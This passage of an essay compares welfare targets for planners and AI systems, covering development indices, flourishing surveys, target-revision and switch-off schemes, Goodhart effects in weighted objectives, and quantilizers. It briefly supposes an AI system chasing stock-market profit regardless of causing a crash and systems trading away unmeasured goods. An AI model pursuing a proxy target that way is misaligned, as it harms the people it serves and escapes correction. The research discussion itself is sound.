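Of the seven goods in the table, the index covers only some knowledge, which it approximates by time spent in school. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on both life expectancy and schooling and has an income of $20,000 per head, giving it an index of about 0.865. If everyone doubled their income by giving up their evenings with friends, and nothing else changed, the index would rise to about 0.902, even though a list theorist might well think people's lives had become worse.

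The index does limit this pressure. Income above $75,000 per head adds nothing to the score, and neither does life expectancy above 85. If a country reached both limits and had enough schooling, sacrificing more friendship or art would not raise its score.

The UK's Office for National Statistics instead began its well-being program in 2010 by consulting the public on what mattered to them. It then drew up measures covering areas such as relationships, health, work and leisure, education and the natural environment. The 41 measures that Taylor mentions included people's satisfaction with their family life, whether they had someone to rely on, and how many took part in the arts. People also rated how worthwhile they found the things they did.

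The UK set therefore does much better on the first two steps of the test. It has some coverage of friendship and beauty, but little of religious life or of ways of living that few people want. Because the office publishes the measures separately, a minister has no single score to maximize. But if a policy improves health and reduces participation in the arts, she can't tell from the measures whether people are better off.

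Haq needed a number that could attract attention, and British statisticians needed a picture the public would recognize. Their choices were reasonable for those purposes. The Human Development Index is more worrying when someone treats it as a complete statement of what a government should pursue.

### Do the other goods rise with income?

The omissions would matter less if the missing goods reliably increased along with the ones the index counts. Surveys of meaning in life suggest that they don't always. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries and found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives than people in poor countries, but less likely to find them meaningful.

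The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* reports data from the 2007 Gallup World Poll, which surveyed more than 140,000 people. The poll included the question, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Richer countries had higher suicide rates.

Social support may follow a different pattern from meaning. The blogger Connor Wood reports that in the same study, people in richer countries were more likely to have someone to count on in times of trouble. Income would then be a fair guide to this kind of support, though a poor guide to meaning. Wood finds the result odd, because religious people usually report more support, and suspects that the question didn't translate well.

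A more recent survey, reported in *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of goods. It includes answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries, most of them interviewed in 2023. Its index combines 12 questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers started from what they saw as common ground between cultures, so their index can show which goods are lost when a target relies on agreement. It covers much more than survival and health, which counts against the claim that such a target shrinks to the lowest common denominator. But they left out spiritual well-being, observing that the world's religions find it harder to agree on what that is. They also left out the quality of communities and governments, because people may agree less about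 these than about what is good for an individual.

The averages don't follow income closely. The table gives some of them, with and without the two questions on financial security.

| Country | All 12 questions | Without financial security |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.10 | 8.47 |
| Israel | 7.87 | 8.00 |
| Tanzania | 7.19 | 7.48 |
| United States | 7.11 | 7.18 |
| Sweden | 7.10 | 7.04 |
| Japan | 5.89 | 5.93 |

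*The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, which uses the same survey, reports GDP per head of $80,412 in the United States and $1,326 in Tanzania. The American figure is about 60 times as high, but Americans had a slightly lower average score, even when the index included worries about paying for food and housing.

The result depends heavily on which question researchers ask. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compares three questions across the 22 countries. For the first, people imagine a ladder running from the worst possible life for them to the best and say which step they are on. The other two are about how satisfied they are with life as a whole and how happy they usually feel. Lomas and colleagues think the three questions may capture subtly different aspects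 of how people evaluate their lives.

*Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports that richer countries tend to score higher on the ladder but lower on meaning. Sweden came second on the ladder and 19th on meaning. VanderWeele adds that the ladder seems to make people think about money and status. A planner who checked her target against the ladder alone could conclude that income captured most of what mattered, partly because the question had made people think about income.

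### Individuals and countries

Within a country, people with more of the core goods usually have more of the richer goods too. VanderWeele and colleagues found that employed people averaged 7.20 on the flourishing index, compared with 6.51 for unemployed people looking for work. The gap ranged from 1.50 points in the United States to 0.09 in Kenya. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* found mostly positive links among the 12 answers, though some were much stronger in some countries than in others.

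Meaning shows the difference between individuals and countries most clearly. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of earlier research, reports that individuals who find more meaning in their lives tend to be more satisfied, but that the correlation between average meaning and average satisfaction across countries was −0.33. For example, a Swede may gain both when she finds a good job, even though Swedes on average have more satisfaction and less meaning than people in some poorer country.

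A planner has some reason to expect that getting an unemployed person into work will improve other parts of his life. She has much less reason to expect such improvements from a policy that makes the whole country richer, because that policy may also change how people worship, raise children and spend time with their neighbors.

Religion may explain part of the national pattern. Oishi and Diener found that people in poor countries reported more meaning partly because they were more religious, and this held after controlling for education, birth rates and individualism. Wood points to Senegal and Yemen, which were about as poor as Haiti but more religious, and where people reported much more meaning. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 on the index, compared with 6.86 for those who never attended. The difference was 2.33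 points in Hong Kong and 0.15 in India.

These figures give even a non-believer some reason to count the decline of religious life as a loss. They don't show that religion causes the difference. One explanation in the review of earlier research is that people become more religious to cope with misery. If so, a country's people could lose some meaning as they grew richer because they no longer needed religion's consolation. A hedonist would probably accept that exchange, but a list theorist who valued meaning for its own sake might not.

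All this evidence is self-reported. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people in different cultures may understand the same question or scale differently, and they advise against treating the averages as a ranking. Japan's low scores, for example, might reflect a habit of choosing numbers near the middle, although Japan also scored low on questions with only two possible answers. The study included no low-income countries, and it measured many goods with a single question.

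Self-reports can also miss lost goods. The index includes a question about whether people are content with their friendships, and someone who has never had a close friend may honestly answer that she is. It has no questions about knowledge or beauty. The mathematicians working on solved problems would give the same answers as those making discoveries. A list theorist who found a high score in every country would still have to ask what people knew, what they had achieved and how well their friends knew them.

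### What people would trade

The fourth step of the test is to ask how much of the core someone would give up for another good. For their 2014 paper *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot put a similar question to about 4,600 Americans, asking them to choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of well-being. From these choices the economists estimated relative marginal utilities, or how much people value a little more of one aspect compared with a little more of another.

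People placed high value on happiness and satisfaction with life, but also on aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by their principles. Health and security belong in almost any core. The importance of family, freedom and principles suggests that many people would reject a future that protected only the core, even without being asked to think about philosophy first.

The method is useful because it gives a planner weights that she can't get from agreement among theorists. However, the weights come from people's stated preferences, so desire theorists have more reason to trust them than hedonists or list theorists do. The weights are also averages, so a good that matters enormously to a few people can look unimportant.

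A planner who optimizes hard has an additional problem, because the weights apply only to small changes in people's current lives. Someone with six close friends might give up seeing one of them in exchange for better health, but she might not give up her last friend for the same improvement. A planner who measured the weights once and kept using them could go on making an exchange that people no longer wanted.

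### Futures that miss most of what is possible

Losses like these could be very large in the long run. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still miss most of the value open to it. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that if we survive, the future will be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then gain 2% of the best future's value, while making the futures in which we survive as good as possible would gain 72%. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, though the argument depends heavily on the 10%.

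He and Moorhouse defend a low figure by describing what they call a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. They then look for ways this world might still fall far short.

One of these is a mistake about well-being. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists give similar advice today, because money, education and health help people on all three views. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the theories. It might fill the world with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. A list theorist would think that world had lost almost everything of value. But if hedonism is true, a world of friendship, discovery and art might waste resources that could have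 produced far more bliss. Each future fails the test on at least one theory, so the planner can't find a safe choice just by adding more goods.

They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a very low score on one would ruin the result. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Similarly, severe depression can spoil a life that is going well in every other way.

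A core-only target scores very differently depending on whether the goods are added or multiplied. In the earlier four-good example, adding them gives the core-only plan 14.1 out of a possible 20, or about 70% of the available value. Multiplying them gives zero, because the plan contains no friendship or achievement. Neither model seems right for every good. Most people would say that a life without friendship is badly damaged, but few would call a life without religion or mathematics worthless.

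The main reply is a view that MacAskill and Moorhouse call easygoing liberalism. On this view, what matters is that people can live the lives they want, and which lives they choose isn't very important. Material abundance and personal freedom would then be enough for a future at least half as good as the best one.

The easygoing liberal has a strong argument based on a gamble. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than that utopia for certain. Many people would find this absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their position isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for an outcome is different from being entitled to gamble with other people's lives.

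They answer that it's surprisingly hard to state a plausible, easygoing moral view. If value grows in proportion to resources, for example, a future comes close to the best only if it uses almost all the available resources in a very specific way. They also think our intuitions may mislead us, because people tend to expect the next attainable improvement to give them nearly everything they want, then find that it doesn't. That is a reason to distrust the intuition about the gamble, but it doesn't show how much better the best future would be. Someone who rejects the idea that a galaxy of happy people is billions of times better than one happy planet can reasonably remain unconvinced.

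Easygoing liberalism gives little support to a core-only planner, though. Its defenders think the common-sense utopia is good because people in it are free to pursue friendship, religion, research or anything else they care about. If the planner took the resources for those pursuits and spent them on slightly longer lives, the easygoing liberal would object too.

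## Keeping the richer goods in the target

A planner whose target leaves out too much can still rely on agreement between theories of well-being. The smallest change she can make is to decide how much of the core is enough.

### Setting a floor

With a floor, the planner secures the core up to a set level and spends the rest on the richer goods. If she splits the rest equally among achievement, knowledge and intense enjoyment in the twelve-unit example, each plan gets the same score under all three theories.

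| Floor for the core | Each richer good | Score on every theory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.86 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 3.89 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

A floor of 9 gives the best plan, but any floor between 3 and 12 beats the core-only plan on all three theories.

A floor works less well when money is short. With a budget of 8 units, the best plan puts 6 into the core and two-thirds of a unit into each richer good, for a score of 3.27. A planner with a floor of 9 puts all 8 into the core and scores 2.83. With any budget below 9, she spends exactly as a core-only planner would.

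A similar view in political philosophy, sufficientarianism, holds that what matters for justice is that everyone has enough. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main objections to it. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The smallest gain to someone below the threshold outweighs the largest gain to someone above it. Once everyone has enough, the view offers little guidance, which is why the planner in the example needed a separate rule for the remainder. The view also requires society to keep resupplying people who squander what they receive, though this objection matters more for a theory of justice than for a welfare target.

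The first objection is less serious if the planner can say what the floor is for. Kuppler and colleagues describe two proposals. Len Doyal and Ian Gough take physical health and autonomy as the basic needs, and say that meeting them requires, among other things, an appropriate education and "significant primary relationships". Elizabeth Anderson asks what people need to take part in society as equals, free from domination. On either proposal, the floor includes some knowledge or companionship as well as food and medicine.

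The floor for health needs particular care. A floor set at a level of health faces Arrow's objection about patients whom no treatment can make well. Guaranteeing access to a fixed set of treatments avoids this objection, but officials will feel pressure to add every new treatment to the set, and the floor may rise until nothing remains above it.

Prioritarians use no threshold. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so its moral value declines gradually as the recipient becomes better off. The square roots in the twelve-unit example apply much the same weighting to goods. The usual objection is that tiny gains to very many comfortable people can outweigh a large gain to one person in misery. A planner could reasonably combine the two views by giving strict priority to a low floor, where no one is hungry or left with untreated illness, and gradually declining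 priority to gains above it.

### Protecting what the target leaves out

A floor limits how much the planner allocates to the core, but she must still know which other goods should get the rest. She could leave those goods out of her score and promise not to reduce them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this prevents the damage their theorems describe. If the uncounted goods stay at their present levels, and the planner values the counted goods correctly given those levels, every rise in her score is an equal rise in true value.

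In the four-good example, a core-only planner who starts with 3 units of each good ends with a total value of 14.1. If she has to hold friendship and achievement at 3, she can still raise health and resources to 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8.

But a society that starts with 3 units each of health and resources and 6.4 each of the other two already uses nearly the whole budget. The planner can do almost nothing for it, and total value stays near 18.8 instead of rising to 20. Like the Pareto rule, this kind of protection favors whatever exists now, so if the previous government closed the orchestras, they stay closed.

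Keeping the richer goods in the target is also hard to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the uncounted goods are presumably numerous and partly unknown, and that researchers have tried to get around this by limiting an AI system's overall effects on the world. A planner who has studied the rival theories has an advantage because they name many of the goods she should protect, but she still has to measure them. A ministry can count orchestras, but it would struggle to notice that people's friendships had become shallower.

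### Revising the target along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people change the target while the system pursues it. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either keep the target, replace it or switch the system off.

This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the system destroys a lot of friendship for a tiny gain in health before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it takes from uncounted goods only what it can use to increase counted ones.

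People can then choose the target by a good's "sensitivity", which is the value of a little more of the good divided by the resources it would use:

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the amount of good *i*, *U* is true value and *C* measures the use of resources. In the four-good example this comes to 1/(2*sᵢ*), so the scarcest goods have the highest sensitivity. If the target contains the most sensitive goods, an efficient system that raises its score also raises true value, as long as it doesn't go far from where it started. People can repeat the process, checking often and updating the target each time.

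Suppose that people in the society with 3 units each of health and resources, and 6.4 each of the other two goods, can put only two goods in the target at a time. They start with health and resources, and the system takes everything it needs from friendship. When all three goods reach about 4.4, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. Total value is then 19.7, which is short of 20 but well above the 14.1 that the same system would have reached if nobody had intervened.

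To reach 20, people have to combine the two remedies. At each step they put the most and the least sensitive goods in the target and hold the rest fixed. Here the system would trade some achievement for a scarcer good, then for another, until all four goods were at 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best state if returns diminish, but they acknowledge that both halves of it are hard to carry out.

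Revision suits the planner because she needs to know only what people would trade now. The weights Benjamin and his co-authors estimated from Americans' choices could serve her well if she re-estimated them every year, but they wouldn't settle the dispute between theories. A hedonist and a list theorist can disagree about which good is most sensitive even when they look at the same society.

The proof requires the system to change the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and to leave them able to change its target. But some losses can't be corrected afterward. People can't revive a language, for example, once its last speaker has died. People might also adapt to a loss, so that a generation that grew up with lunch clubs instead of close friends finds nothing missing and renews the target.

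### Giving contested goods some weight

The planner can also include the richer goods in the target itself through a weighted sum. Armstrong examines when this avoids extreme results in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. He imagines an AI agent with 1,000 units to invest in a list of 1,005 things people might care about, with diminishing returns on each. The agent knows that people care about five specific items and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100.

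If the agent counts only the five known goods, it invests 200 units in each and nothing in the rest, as a core-only planner would. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105 goods, it still favors the five but invests a little in the others, because each has a one in ten chance of mattering. It can stop neglecting the goods missing from its list without finding out which they are.

Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain goods 40 times as expensive. The averaging agent almost abandons them, even though people very probably care about some of them. So he has the agent maximize the expected minimum level among the goods people care about. When there are about 40 expensive goods, the agent is almost certain that at least one matters, so it invests in everything.

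This resembles maximin across theories, but here the minimum is a claim about value, that a life is only as good as its weakest part, and the agent still averages over its uncertainty. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues against taking the minimum across rival accounts of value. Suppose a trillion trillion features of the world might be necessary for anything to have value, and only one of them is. A planner who takes the minimum has to treat every one as necessary. If one is already missing, she will give up almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of restoring it. The post also argues that anyone with a good reason for such caution can account for it in the weighted sum by penalizing the outcome she fears.

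### When a weighted sum goes to extremes

A weighted sum can still neglect contested goods. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that should spend its time in one of two squares and assigns a 50.1% probability to the left one and 49.9% to the right. If each turn in the correct square is always worth 1, the robot goes left and stays there forever. Someone who didn't know in advance which square would be likelier would approve of this apparent mistake, because walking back and forth wastes turns.

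If each further turn in a square is worth even slightly less than the last, the policy changes and the robot keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks this is why the first policy seems wrong to us. We know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both, and an objective that only adds up quantities leaves this out.

He lists four conditions under which we needn't worry unduly about such extremes:

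1. The system maximizes a weighted mixture of the candidate objectives, not just the likeliest one.
2. The correct objective is among the candidates and doesn't get an unfairly low weight, for example because it is complicated.
3. The objectives are on comparable scales.
4. The objectives include any diminishing returns.

Armstrong thinks the second is probably the hardest to ensure. The third and fourth can interact badly. Suppose the planner divides 12 units between knowledge *k* and enjoyment *e*. A list theorist scores knowledge at √*k*, while a hedonist thinks each extra unit of enjoyment is worth as much as the last and scores enjoyment at *e*. With equal weights, the planner maximizes √*k* + *e* and gives knowledge only a quarter of a unit, and she would give it the same amount if she had 1,200 units to divide.

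A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that objectives with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the rest, and Armstrong proposed rescaling the objectives. If the planner divides each score by the best score the budget allows, knowledge gets a quarter of the budget, whether the total is 12 units or 1,200. This is a large improvement, but it depends on a choice of scale that neither theorist has to accept.

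Conflicts between objectives are harder to resolve. In one version of Armstrong's example, the robot stops at a compromise square worth 0.7 by one standard and 0.5 by the other. In another version, one square is worth 1.5 by the first standard and −0.1 by the second, and another square has the reverse values. The robot picks the square worth −0.1 by the less likely standard. The conflict between the ascetic and the lover of enjoyment is similar.

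As in the four-good example, moderate errors in the weights matter less than leaving a good out. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* points out that if a target mentions only GDP and human survival, no choice of weights will make a system pursue flourishing. Putting a good in the wrong category can be as bad as omitting it. If a planner counts friendship as one benefit among many when a life without it is worthless, she may trade it away for enough of something else.

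She also can't check her credences against experience as a weather forecaster can, because she never finds out whether a theory such as hedonism is true. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, points out that someone can follow the rules of probability and still be poorly calibrated. For example, things she calls 30% likely might happen half the time. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented that Armstrong's argument assumes the system can't learn more about what people value. If it can, Shah thinks, fixing even a weighted mixture as its target is almost always a mistake.

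### Optimizing less hard

All these repairs change what the planner counts or what she may do. She could instead keep an imperfect target and pursue it less aggressively. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, called quantilizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

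A quantilizer starts with a range of options that people already consider fairly safe, such as things a human might do in its place. It ranks them by its target, keeps the best fraction *q* and chooses from these at random. If *q* is 0.1, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original range, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of choosing from the original range. In general, the limit is a factor of 1/*q*. At *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the original range, and as *q* approaches zero it comes close to maximizing.

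*When to use quantilization* explains that the rule takes this form because, if we limit how much more likely any option may become, no other method achieves a higher expected score on the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the rule to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chooser will very probably be fine without inspecting any of them.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 budgets of the kind that past governments adopted. Ten of them eliminate support for everything except health and income, and these ten score highest on her core-only target. If she maximizes, she is certain to pick one of the ten. If she chooses at random from the top 100, her chance of picking one is 10%. That is ten times the 1% chance she would have if she chose at random from all 1,000, which is exactly the limit. Over ten such choices from the top 100, she has about a 65% chance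 of picking a ruinous budget at least once. Choosing from only the top ten gives her no protection, because all ten are ruinous.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent, which explores every state and then settles in one chosen at random from all those with a high enough observed reward. The agent's loss is close to zero if misleading rewards are rare, but they may not be rare for a core-only planner. Her target leaves friendship and achievement out of every budget's score, and the budgets that provide least for them tend to score best.

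In the four-good example, suppose past budgets range evenly from 3 units each of health and resources to the maximum of 7.07, with friendship and achievement sharing the remaining capacity equally. If the planner quantilizes by choosing at random from the top tenth, total value averages 16.9, compared with 14.1 if she maximizes, and her score falls by only 3%. Quantilizing therefore limits the damage from a bad target, but she would do better still by ignoring the target and choosing at random from the whole range, which gives an average total value of 19.3.

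Cross and colleagues take their results on harmful targets as a reason to design AI systems that limit optimization, such as quantilizers. But a quantilizer seldom picks an excellent plan that is also unusual. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted range of options would come from. If it comes from past policy, and past governments never supported a minority's language, the quantilizer probably won't support it either.

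### Leaving the richer goods to people

A liberal like Rawls would have the planner provide the means and let people find the richer goods for themselves, so the planner would not need to assign weights to those goods.

This works well for friendship, which mostly requires free time, freedom of movement and other people, but less well for goods that many people have to pay for together. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town would each get $50 worth of pleasure a year from free concerts in the park, and an orchestra to play them costs $30,000. If everyone paid $30, each would be $20 better off. But each resident would do even better by letting the others pay, so the orchestra may never exist even though everyone wants it and can afford their share.

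Tickets would solve the problem for a concert hall but not for a mathematical proof that anyone can read. Another solution is a conditional pledge, which commits each person to pay only if enough others do. The government could also give every citizen a voucher to spend on any cultural, religious or scientific association, so that the planner would not rank the associations. Forty monks might still not have enough vouchers to keep a monastery open, and vouchers would not bring back the households that left the village when the festival ended.

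Some liberals accept a larger role for the state. Dworkin argued in a 1985 essay that a government may support the arts so that later generations inherit a rich culture to choose from. The government doesn't have to say that one choice is better than another, and the people who benefit most can't pay because they haven't been born. This is a good reason to support music or a language in general. It is less helpful for choosing between an opera house and a monastery, where the planner seems to need some view of what makes people's lives go well.

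### Theories for particular people

She might find it easier to agree on such a view if she asked about one group of people at a time. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on the need for theory in well-being policy, argues that different situations call for different standards of well-being. A paramedic who asks a man whether he is all right wants to know if he is injured, while an old friend who asks the same question wants to know much more. Alexandrova recommends "mid-level" theories of what well-being consists in for a particular kind of person in particular circumstances.

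She and Ramesh Raghavan developed one for children. On their account, a child does well if she develops the abilities that suit her stage of life and are likely to equip her for a successful future, and also engages with the world as a child should, with curiosity, spontaneity and emotional security. Without the second condition, a planner could value childhood only as preparation and fill it with drills.

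A target for children based on this theory would include exploration, play and secure attachment as well as food and vaccines. A hedonist can accept most of these goods because curious and secure children tend to be happy, and a list theorist can accept them as good in themselves. Desire theorists may be more flexible about children, since few people think that a four-year-old's present wants determine what is good for her. It therefore seems possible for these theorists to agree on richer goods for one group even when their general theories differ widely.

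The agreement has limits because people have to decide what counts as a successful future, and Amish parents who want their children to stay in the community will answer differently from a ministry of education. A planner would also need many such theories, including ones for hospital patients, new parents and people near retirement. These theories would help each ministry set its own target, but the prime minister would still have to compare benefits defined in different ways.

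### Recording why people value things

The most ambitious repair changes how a target represents values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need to be aligned together with the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and governments. Its example is a person who wants meaningful connection. A social media platform records this as daily active users, advertisers see it as ad impressions, and investors as quarterly revenue, with each step discarding more of what the person wanted.

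They blame this partly on two common ways of representing values. One is a ranking of preferences, which shows what people choose but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. The other is plain text, such as written principles for a chatbot, which leaves the system to work out what a value is and how values relate to one another.

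Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. These would have to meet three requirements:

- They should distinguish values from cravings, fads and the effects of manipulation.
- They should represent things people value together, such as trust within a community. In debates about schools, for instance, test scores can crowd out the shared aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens, because nobody has a way to express it.
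- They should carry the reasons behind a value into new situations.

The third would help most with a robust target. Suppose one man sees his friends because they cheer him up and another because they know him well. The two men might look the same in a ranking of preferences, and also in a shared core that includes friendship. If someone then invents a drug that relieves loneliness, the first man might lose little by taking it instead of seeing his friends, while the second would lose what he cared about. A system that recorded their reasons could tell the difference before it acted. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI assistant learns that a user asking about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

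They say that thick models needn't impose a single vision of the good life, because a model can limit what counts as a value without saying which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence. But the limit may not be neutral, because someone has to decide whether the grass-counter's overriding desire is a considered value or a compulsion. The rival theorists also disagree about what either answer would mean for her welfare.

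Thick models are also still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and developing them will require several disciplines to work together, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge.
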